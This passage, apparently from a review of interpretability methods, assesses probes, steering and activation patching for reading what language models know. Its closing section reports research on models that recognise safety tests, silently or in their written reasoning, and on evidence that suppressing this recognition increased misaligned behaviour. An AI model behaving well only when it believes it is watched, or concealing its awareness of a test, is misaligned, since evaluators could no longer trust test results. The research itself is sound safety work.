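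Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with the answer Yes (x⁺) and once with the answer No (x⁻). The two hidden states differ in an obvious way, because one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average of all the Yes states from each Yes state, and does the same for the No states. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true. Training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

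L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first bracket measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could get zero here by giving 0.5 every time, so the second bracket rewards confidence by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and if they are 1 and 0, it is zero. The second bracket would not work alone either, because a probe could reduce it to zero by giving both versions a probability of 0.

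This loss pushes every answer towards certainty, so the probe's probabilities do not measure how sure the model is. The loss also cannot be used to distinguish true from false, because it stays the same when all of a consistent probe's answers are reversed. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate, so a score could not fall below 50 percent.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, while a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The models' own answers were right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after the researchers moved the cut-off so that the models gave each of the two answers equally often. This change closed about half of the gap between the models' own answers and CCS.

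The most suggestive result came from a model called UnifiedQA. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed accurate, going from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The wrong examples did not mislead most of the other models, so the same test could not be run on them.

### Why consistency was not enough

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple factual statements and their negations. The linear probes reached a loss of 0.002 to 0.004, almost perfect by the method's standard, but their accuracy was only 53 to 56 percent. Their outputs were logically consistent but had little to do with truth.

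Training with labels did not solve the problem, since the probes Levinstein and Herrmann trained this way failed on negated sentences. A probe that ignored the word "not" would fail this way, because it would get every negated statement backwards.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the CCS loss. A probe can do this by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a company. If the question mentions a company, the probe gives the Yes version a probability of 1 and the No version 0. Otherwise, it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

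The loss therefore does not distinguish truth from countless other features, and in the experiments the methods tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the hidden states. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about this work by one of the researchers, describes prompts that included the opinions of Alice, an anti-capitalist who always answers questions about companies wrongly and all others correctly. About half of the probes learned a feature for Alice's attitude instead of one for truth.

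Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later estimated a chance of over 95 percent that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems, and a 70 percent chance that consistency methods in general would not. Few people now treat CCS as a way to read a model's beliefs, but pairing an answer with its opposite is still useful for designing labels.

### Random labels and description length

A probe trained with labels might learn the task from its examples without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes that predict a word's part of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the researcher first assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adjective, and then relabels the whole text to match. Since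 these labels are arbitrary, a probe can score well only by memorising them.

A probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on random ones. If a probe gets 95 percent on real labels and 90 percent on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its accuracy could come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

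*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that random tags make the control task unnatural. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, so a probe's performance on it may be weak evidence of how the probe handles the real task.

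When testing a claim about what a model knows, a random-label control is informative only if it preserves a pattern that the probe might exploit. If no person, company or book appears in both the training and the test questions, memorised labels are useless at test time, and the control will score near chance however the real probe works.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls to test probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at each position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main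 probes beat the shuffled control, with an average lead in AUC of about 0.26 for the Qwen model and 0.28 for the Llama model, so position alone did not explain their success.

Another check measures how much effort a probe needs. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), treat the labels as a message to someone who already has the hidden states. The better the hidden states predict the labels, the shorter the message can be. One version sends the labels in batches and retrains the probe after each batch to help compress the next.

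Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half of them positive, which would take 1,000 bits to send without a probe. If a probe becomes 90 percent accurate after 50 examples, the first 50 labels take about 50 bits and the other 950 take about 0.47 bits each, for a total of about 500. If another probe needs 800 examples to become equally accurate, the total is about 890 bits. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two results, but the description lengths show that the labels are much easier to extract in the first case. The method also removes the need to tune the probe for high selectivity.

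Neither check can detect a shortcut in the questions. If all the difficult questions mention a recent year, for example, a probe can learn that pattern quickly and will have a short description length.

### What the words alone predict

To find such shortcuts, the researcher trains another classifier on only the text. Kazei argues that studies of correctness probes usually omit this control, although they commonly report accuracies of 80 to 90 percent. For example, a set of questions may combine easy ones about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can then predict which answers are right from the date alone.

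Kazei broke this connection by adding 153 obscure questions about older events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of them wrong. The text-only classifiers used the question's words, its subject area, simple features such as its length, and in one case a category that reflected its expected difficulty.

The probe's accuracy in predicting correct answers was 2.4 points higher than that of the best of these classifiers on the whole set, and 2.5 points lower on the obscure questions. Both differences were within the noise. Probing the same model's hidden states gave a larger lead, 7.4 points, in predicting whether it would refuse a question or make up a wrong answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, tested on two other sets of questions, the correctness probe beat the text-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points. One possible reason, which Kazei mentions,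 is that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

Bhandari and colleagues instead tried to design labels that a probe couldn't predict through shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. A right answer followed by "True" and a wrong one followed by "False" count as positive, while the two mismatched combinations count as negative. With equal numbers of all four combinations, an answer's length or style alone doesn't predict the label.

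This weakens such shortcuts but doesn't eliminate them, contrary to the researchers' claim. If right answers tend to be shorter, a probe can still do well by accepting "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. A linear probe can't combine the two cues unless the model has already combined them, but the small neural networks that performed best in this study can. A classifier trained on both the answer's length and the added word would show how much of the score this shortcut could explain.

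### New topics and new forms

A shortcut that works in one dataset often fails in another, so the next check is to test the probe on material that differs from its training data in form as well as topic. The probes failed on Levinstein and Herrmann's negations, even though these covered the same subjects as the ordinary statements. Villuri and colleagues held out whole logical structures in the logic experiment for the same reason.

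Artificial examples can make a probe look better than it is. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic examples. Some were plausible true and false statements drawn from tables, and others were generated from question collections to suit each model. The results on two open models only partly confirmed earlier findings, and probes still had difficulty generalising to the model-generated statements.

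More recent results are somewhat better. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and tested them without retraining on two others. The AUCs for three small models were between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval, and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects. Probes trained on the usual right-or-wrong labels did worse in five of the six comparisons. For Gemma 2 2B, the usual probe's AUC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

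These probes found more information than a single direction could hold. Bhandari and colleagues compressed each of Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 numbers to 64 and retrained the probe. The retrained probe kept 85 percent of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA, but only 56 percent on PopQA. A simple probe that works well on familiar questions may therefore miss much of the information that would carry over to new ones.

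Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. In Kazei's experiments, Llama's correctness probe kept about 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when it was moved between three datasets, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma. Some models evidently have a correctness signal that is not specific to one dataset, but AUCs of 0.57 to 0.74 are far too low to determine whether a model knows a particular fact.

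### Another model's hidden states

A probe that passes all these tests may still be reading something that any capable model would represent, such as how famous the person in the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by using one model's hidden states to predict which questions another model answers correctly. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an embedding model, which is built to turn texts into lists of numbers. Each model read only the question. If Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's correct answers as well as Qwen's own do, the probe has found nothing specific to Qwen.

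On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over the best alternative. For factual questions, Gemma's hidden states beat it by 0.017 to 0.021 in AUC, but the differences for Llama and Qwen were between −0.012 and 0.002. For mathematics problems, no model's own hidden states did better than the best alternative.

However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so if Llama's hidden states show that Llama can recall an answer, they will usually predict Qwen's success too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

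On these questions, probes on the model's own states beat the best alternative in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The AUC was higher by 0.015 to 0.034, about 5 percent of the distance from the best alternative to a perfect 1.0. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it came from recalling facts. In mathematics there was still no consistent advantage, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which is available to every model.

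The reported figures imply that even the models' own probes had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, averaged over layers. The comparison puts the other model at a disadvantage, because any sign of its success points to the wrong answer. The lead is good evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but it doesn't measure how useful that information would be in practice.

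A model that fails this test may still know the fact. For example, two models that both know the capital of Australia may have equally informative hidden states. The test is essential for the stronger claim that a model has special access to its own knowledge, beyond simply having it.

### Truth, recall or probability

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether its answer is true. They distinguish two kinds of false answer. Some have no basis in anything the model has learned, and their hidden states form distinct clusters that a probe can detect. Others come from a misleading association in the training data. Their hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detection methods fail on them.

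The BMW answer to the question about the B58 bus looks like a misleading association, since BMW does make something called a B58. Gekhman's probe still ranked Volvo above BMW, so the overlap can't be complete. But a probe that mostly detects recall will be least reliable on confident, plausible mistakes, which users most need to catch.

A probe may also be detecting which answers the model is more likely to give. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the total probability that a model gives to each answer, and used this to choose pairs of right and wrong answers for training. The right answer was always the more probable of the pair in some training sets and always the less probable in others, but the label was correctness in both cases. On the same test questions, probes trained on the first kind of set chose the right answer more often than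 a simple output score did, while probes trained on the second kind chose it less often than the score. This happened in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

In another test, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of *wrong* answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe picked the right answer to 78 percent of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 50 percent when answers were ranked by the average log-probability of their tokens. The direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed from right and wrong answers reached 80 percent on ARC-Challenge with a Qwen model of the same size. Armstrong and colleagues' "correctness" direction may therefore have measured much the same preference that the model would show if given a lettered list of options.

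Labelling examples by correctness is not enough to produce a correctness probe, because a probe uses whichever difference best separates its training examples, and that difference may be probability. Models may still have a separate representation of truth that is harder for a probe to read.

The same doubt applies to Gekhman's probe, because it was trained on questions the model had answered correctly, so the right answers were also the likely ones. The probe ranked answers much better than the model's probability of generating them did, so it can't have learned only that probability. It may have learned something closer to P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. The most informative test questions are those where every output score ranks a wrong answer above the right one, because a probe that tracks those scores should then disagree with one that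 tracks truth.

### Confirming a distinction that does not exist

High probe scores can also support a false hypothesis. For *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) collected 100 sentences for each of five English constructions, such as the passive. Linguists regard the sentences in each group as examples of a single construction, but the researchers used an automatic clustering method to divide each group in two, based on the hidden states of a small model, Pythia 1.4B. They then trained a linear probe to tell the halves apart, as if testing the hypothesis that they were different constructions.

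The probes appeared to confirm the invented distinctions, with F-scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 to 0.99. In the one exception, the method found only a single cluster, so there was nothing to probe. Real constructions scored lower, at 0.79 to 0.93. Dunn and Eida could find no grammatical difference between the invented groups, one of which contained "he bought a gatehouse" and the other "He bought a postcard".

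The test was partly circular. K-means clustering always separates two groups with a flat boundary, which is also the kind of boundary a linear probe fits, so a high score was almost guaranteed. If a linguist had invented a false distinction without looking at the hidden states, a probe for it might well have scored poorly. The experiment does show how searching a model's hidden states can appear to confirm its own findings. Someone who finds two clusters, names one "deception" and trains a probe to recognise it will get an excellent score whether or not the name is accurate. A fair test needs a definition that other people can use to label new examples before anyone looks at the hidden states.

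### Readers that answer in words

An ordinary probe can only answer the question it was built for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's hidden states. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a few placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a hidden state v from the model under study to the oracle's own hidden state h, after scaling the two to the same length:

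new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage. They then used the oracle on models with facts or habits that were new to it. For models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used hidden states.

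But an oracle is a language model, so its answer may come from its own knowledge. It might also reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states and give an answer that anyone who had read the prompt could give. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier kinds of reader for both problems. On factual questions such as which currency a country uses, a trained reader based on Llama got 64 percent right, and so did the same model when given only the text and no hidden states. Reconstructing the text from the hidden states and answering from that alone worked as well as the trained reader on most of the tasks.

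Li and colleagues then trained a model on biographies of invented people, and neither reader could recover any of the people's attributes from its hidden states. Next they tested a reader that had learned the biographies on a model that had not. That model's hidden states held no information about the attributes, but the trained reader still gave the attribute from the biography 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the reader was clearly attributing some of its own knowledge to the other model.

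Activation Oracles did better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave the models only a name. For the open models, the oracle was about 14 percent accurate, compared with 5 percent for a reader with no training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35 percent accurate. The oracles had not learned these facts, which were also not in the prompt, so some of the information must have come from the hidden states.

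But the open models answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle was a poor substitute for asking them. It was also often wrong, and its output didn't show which answers were uncertain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles are still hard to evaluate because they may only be reconstructing the text, although better training data and hidden states from several layers help.

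For now, an oracle's answer is best treated as a lead. Before relying on it, a researcher should ask the oracle the same question with only the text of the prompt, and again with hidden states from a model that lacks the fact. If it gives the same answer in either case, the hidden states were not its source.

### What each result would support

The controls in a probing experiment limit how strong a claim its result can support. The table applies only if the researcher chose the probe, the layer and the test questions in advance. None of the results in it would show that the model uses the information, because showing that requires an intervention.

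| Result | Claim it would support | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats chance on new examples | This kind of probe can recover the labels | Cues in the text, or labels taken from the hidden states |
| It beats random labels that preserve a suspected pattern | The probe is not relying on that pattern alone | Any pattern the control did not preserve |
| It needs few examples, so its description length is short | The information is easy to extract | An easy shortcut |
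| It beats the best text-only classifier | The hidden states add to the text features tried | A cue that the classifier missed |
| It works on new topics, negations and datasets | The probe reads something general | Recall, popularity or the model's own preference |
| It beats a probe on another model's states where the two models disagree | The hidden states contain information specific to this model | A general sense of familiarity, without the answer itself |
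| It picks right answers where every output score tried prefers wrong ones | The hidden states contain knowledge that those scores miss | An output score that nobody tried |
| An oracle names a fact that is absent from the prompt and from its own training | The fact came from the model's hidden states | A lucky guess, if the options are few |

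## Testing whether the model uses the information

A hidden state can contain a fact that the rest of the network ignores. As a minimal example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y. Both are 1 when a conclusion is valid and −1 when it is invalid, and the later layers compute the logit margin as

margin = 3x

A probe that reads y classifies the conclusions perfectly, even though y has no effect on the answer. Logistic regression trained on both numbers would weight them equally, because its examples give no way to distinguish them. To find out which number affects the answer, a researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed.

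Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a tag that the model combines with other information to produce its output. Such a tag should affect many different outputs, so an intervention that only makes one word more likely is weak evidence that the model has one.

### Steering along a direction

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a layer and a token, adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state there, and lets the later layers run as usual:

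h′ = h + αv

The direction often comes from a probe's weights, or from the average difference between two groups of hidden states. α sets the size of the change to the hidden state. In the example, adding 2 to x raises the margin by 6, while adding 2 to y leaves the margin unchanged.

If the model uses its verdict on the logic problems, a push towards "valid" should raise the margin for YES and a push the other way should lower it. But pushing along a direction that carried only an inclination to write YES would have the same effect. The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by reversing the question, so that NO is the right reply to a valid conclusion. A push towards "valid" should then favour NO, whereas a push towards writing YES should still favour YES. Changing a single inner state should change all the behaviours that depend on it, as with thirst in Miller's rats.

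### Removing a direction

Removal deletes whatever the hidden state contains along v. If v has length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

A probe that reads only v now gives every case the same score. If the model relied on that direction to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, its margins should no longer separate them. For the smallest model in the logic experiment, the margin's AUC should then fall from 0.887 towards 0.5, while unrelated abilities such as arithmetic should survive. If the probe was reading a by-product that the model doesn't use, the AUC should barely change. The printed answers could not distinguish these two possibilities, because they were all YES from the start.

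If removing the verdict doesn't change the model's answers, the model may still be using it. The network may hold a second copy, or attention may bring the verdict back from another token. Researchers can check by training a new probe on the later layers after the removal. If the probe still recovers the verdict, the removal was incomplete, and the unchanged answers do not show that the model ignores the verdict.

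### Copying a state between runs

Copying, which researchers usually call activation patching, uses values that the network has produced itself. The researcher runs the model on two problems, such as a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differs by a single word. During a second run on the invalid problem, the researcher replaces part of one hidden state with the corresponding part from the valid run. A convenient measure is how far the answer moves towards the other run's answer:

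fraction moved = (margin after copying − original margin) / (other run's margin − original margin)

If the invalid problem has a margin of 2.2, the valid one 3.6, and copying gives 3.3, the fraction is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79.

Copying a small part of the last token's hidden state from one problem to another, such as one direction, is more informative than copying the whole state. Near the end of the network, copying the whole state proves little because it shifts the answer completely to that of the source problem, whatever information the state contains. If the small part carries the verdict on validity, copying it from a valid problem about whales should raise the margin of an invalid problem about trains, while copying it from another invalid problem should have almost no effect. If it carries the wording, the effect should depend on which words the problems share.

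Copying a value can change the output even if the model doesn't take that value to be true. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* studied stories such as one in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is red. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. The study located a part of the hidden state that holds the colour for both kinds of question. Exchanging this part between the two moved the answer 87 to 95 percent of the way towards the other colour, against a floor of 3 percent. A separate mechanism, at the question, selects whether to read out the belief or the reality. Someone who decoded "blue" from the shared part would have found a value that can change the answer, but couldn't tell from it whether blue was Anna's belief or the cup's real colour.

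### Othello-GPT

The best-known demonstration that a network uses what a probe reads is Kenneth Li and colleagues' experiment with Othello-GPT, the network that was trained only on lists of moves. In Othello, each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. On games of randomly chosen legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only about 0.01 percent of the time.

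One explanation for why the board can be decoded from the network's hidden states is that the network keeps track of the board. Another is that the network has learned which moves tend to follow which sequences, and the board can be decoded only because the moves determine it. Even an accurate probe can't show which explanation is right.

So Li's team chose a square, say one with a black disc, and adjusted the network's hidden state in small steps until the probe classified the disc as white. They repeated the adjustment at the following layers, without changing the list of moves in the input, and then checked which next moves the network predicted. If the network relied only on the sequence of moves, it should have kept predicting the old legal moves or produced nonsense. If it used the board, it should have predicted the moves that were legal with the disc changed to white, some of them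 several squares away from that disc.

In each test case, the researchers counted the moves legal on the edited board that the network left out and the illegal ones it included. Editing the network's hidden states reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. When they edited the states to represent boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain by memorised games.

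Their successful probe was a small neural network, since linear probes had error rates above 20 percent. Neel Nanda and two colleagues later found that linear probes work well if the labels are "current player's disc" and "opponent's disc" instead of "black" and "white". The model evidently represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. A researcher who stopped after the first linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the information was not linearly decodable.

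Othello suits this kind of test unusually well because its rules determine exactly which moves an edit should add or remove. Few facts about the world have such precise consequences. If someone edits a model to represent Volvo as the maker of the B58 bus, its answer to "Who makes it?" should change, and perhaps its answers about the bus's country of origin and warranty should too, but there is no complete list of the answers that should change.

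### Steering towards truth

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. They trained linear probes on the hidden states and on single attention heads, the units whose separate contributions make up an attention update. Large models met the accuracy standard well. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which they take as evidence that the models use the information. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data gave directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

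Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard accounts. One of these is minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays a suitable role in the system. Their steering results show that the probes' directions have some connection to behaviour, but it is harder to establish what those directions represent.

Yu and colleagues, whose probes for correctness followed the model's preferences, found the same problem with steering. They built a vector by averaging the differences between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, then added it to the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector helped whichever answer the model already considered more probable more than the other, even when that answer was wrong. If it had represented correctness, it should have helped the right answer on every question.

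The vector worked a little like a lower sampling temperature, which also favours answers that were already likely. On questions that a model mostly gets right, such a vector would raise accuracy and look like a direction for truth. The reversal comes from one fairly small model and two datasets, so it may not hold for every truth direction. But it shows that steering, like probing, needs to be tested on questions where the model prefers a wrong answer, because an average over all questions can hide a failure on these.

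### Making the answer follow a probe

Another approach is to push the model to give the answer that a probe decodes. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. The "knowledge probe" learned to predict the right option, and the "prediction probe" learned to predict the option the model would choose, often with over 90 percent accuracy.

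Their method, KAPPA, edits the hidden state so that the prediction probe gives each option the score that the knowledge probe gave it. For a single option, the smallest edit that does this is

h′ = h + (k − p) × w / |w|²

where k is the knowledge probe's score, p is the prediction probe's score, and w is the prediction probe's list of weights. If the prediction probe gives option B a score of −1 and the knowledge probe gives it 2, the edit raises the prediction score by 3. The full method does this for all the options at once. Park and colleagues applied it at the end of the question and at each token the model then wrote.

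The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after an edit at six layers, with the knowledge probe's score for comparison. BBQ-Age covers age stereotypes, and GSM8K contains school math problems, here with four answer options each.

| Model and questions | Before | After | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
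| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

Ordinary steering with one fixed vector raised Llama's TruthfulQA score to only 62.3 percent. KAPPA also worked on larger models, raising Qwen3 14B's score from 71.6 to 77.7 percent on the same questions.

Park and colleagues infer that many of the models' errors come from a failure to use what they know. The experiment gives good evidence that the prediction probe's directions affect the answer, but much less evidence about the knowledge probe, because KAPPA transfers that probe's output to the directions that drive the answer. If someone trained the knowledge probe to pick the longest option, the same edit would presumably make the model choose long options, but that wouldn't show that the model had known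 they were right. The gain in accuracy comes from the knowledge probe, so any doubt about what that probe learned also applies to the edited model.

This could have happened on BBQ, where "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose it 13 to 27 percent of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38 to 51 percent of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that the model prefers a definite answer even when its hidden states contain the right answer. But the probe learned from labelled BBQ questions, so it could also have learned that "undetermined" is often right, which nobody had told the model.

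Testing the probes on other datasets helps settle such doubts. Probes from TruthfulQA raised agreement between Llama's answers and the knowledge probe on BBQ-Age by 5.72 points, even though the two datasets label their options differently, but most transfers between datasets had limited success. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, an edit at one layer raised accuracy from 41.7 to 44.2 percent, which suggests the directions carry something more general than a preference for an answer letter.

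On four sets of questions that mainly test knowledge, covering social science, science and engineering, school science and medicine, the knowledge probe was never more than 0.2 points better than either model, and was sometimes slightly worse. Qwen got 90.9 percent of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge right when shown three options. The set-ups differ in several ways, but this result supports the suspicion that Armstrong and colleagues' direction owed much of its lead on the same set of questions to a weak baseline, cloze scoring.

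One could test whether the model uses the knowledge probe's directions by moving the hidden state along them while holding the prediction probe's scores fixed. If doing this in the later layers changes the answer, the model still uses those directions there. Park and colleagues found that the two probes' directions in the late layers were almost as far from parallel as random ones, so the result is hard to predict.

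### Three objections to interventions

One objection is that steering can push a network into states it never enters by itself. Suppose the later layers in the two-number example actually compute

margin = 3x + max(0, y − 5)

In ordinary use y is never above 1, so the second term is always zero. When the conclusion is invalid, adding 10 to y raises it from −1 to 9 and raises the margin from −3 to 1, which changes the answer from NO to YES. Although y has never affected an answer before, the experiment would seem to show that y controls the answer.

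To avoid this problem, a researcher can keep the edited state within the range of ordinary ones. This means measuring how far unedited states spread along the direction, using pushes no larger than that, and checking that the effect grows steadily with the size of the push. Copying helps, because a y copied from a valid problem is only 1 and leaves the margin at −3, but a mixture of two ordinary states may not itself be ordinary. An experiment can still be informative when the edited state is strange. Othello-GPT gave the right moves for impossible boards, which is strong evidence because damage would be very unlikely to produce correct moves.

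Removing a direction may also damage something else. If a model stops telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, the removal may have erased the verdict, or it may have left the model unable to read the word "not". The usual control is to remove a random direction, but in a hidden state with thousands of numbers most random directions carry little information, so removing v would probably do more damage even if v didn't carry the verdict. A fairer control is to remove another direction along which the hidden states vary just as much, such as one that separates formal from casual writing. Testing the model on unrelated tasks shows how far the damage spreads. Setting the component along v to its average instead of zero avoids some of the damage, because zero may be an unusual value.

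The hardest objection is that a direction can change behaviour without being what the model normally uses. In the first version of the example, logistic regression finds the direction that weights x and y equally. Steering along it works because it changes x, even though y has no effect. Successful steering therefore shows only that the direction overlaps with something that affects behaviour.

Splitting the direction into parts and testing each one can narrow this down, and so can looking at unedited runs. If the model normally uses v, problems further along v should already have larger margins in those runs, and removing v should weaken that relation. Comparing pushes of equal length also matters, since Yu and colleagues found that some of their vectors steered more strongly than others largely because they were longer.

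### Models that register a test without mentioning it

All these difficulties arise when a model recognises a safety test, which is the most important current example of latent knowledge. Sometimes the model writes that it has noticed the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model.

Such remarks have been common for some time. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48 percent of samples and showed awareness in 14 percent that the test was about alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of evaluation in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's findings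 that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed still more signs of this awareness.

Written reasoning is output, even if users never see it, so these figures do not measure latent knowledge. They may also understate awareness. In its research on metagaming, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay legible in the written text as training continues. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025) from the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often remarked on being tested in three families of extreme scenarios. Anthropic expected the model to be aware even in runs where it made no such remark, and did not trust the results. This was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic had not measured the model's awareness in those runs.

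Measuring awareness that a model doesn't express requires access to its hidden states. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed that linear probes can separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified current safety tests as tests. However, they may be detecting only the neat style in which people write tests, rather than a judgement by the model that "this is a test". Rewriting the same request in both styles, with and without real clues that someone is grading it, would help distinguish these explanations.

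Anthropic has gone further with its own models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of an audit that classified each of the model's turns:

| Result | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Going by the clear cases in the table, silent awareness was about six times as common as written awareness. The model remarked on being tested in 1.1 percent of turns, but the internal measure clearly agreed in only about a quarter of those turns (0.3 percent of all turns). Either the measure misses many cases of awareness, or the model often writes such remarks without a distinctive internal state. If the measure misses silent cases at a similar rate, the true share of silent awareness could be well above the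 measured 6.5 percent.

None of these figures shows that awareness changes what a model does. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it mentioned an alignment test, but Apollo Research found that differences between the test environments explained the overall correlation. Suppose one environment is obviously artificial and offers little reason to cheat, while another is realistic and offers a strong one. The model will mention tests more and cheat less in the first, even if awareness has no effect on its behavior in either.

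An intervention avoids this problem by changing the internal state while keeping the scenario the same. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

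If a model knows it is being tested and behaves better because of it, suppressing its representation of being tested should make misbehaviour more common in tests and change little in real use. But the direction that encodes this may instead carry general caution, or a sense that the situation is fictional, in which case suppressing it should make the model less careful in real conversations too. More misbehaviour in tests would fit both explanations, so the most useful control is to apply the same edit to records of ordinary use, along with pushes of equal size in unrelated directions.

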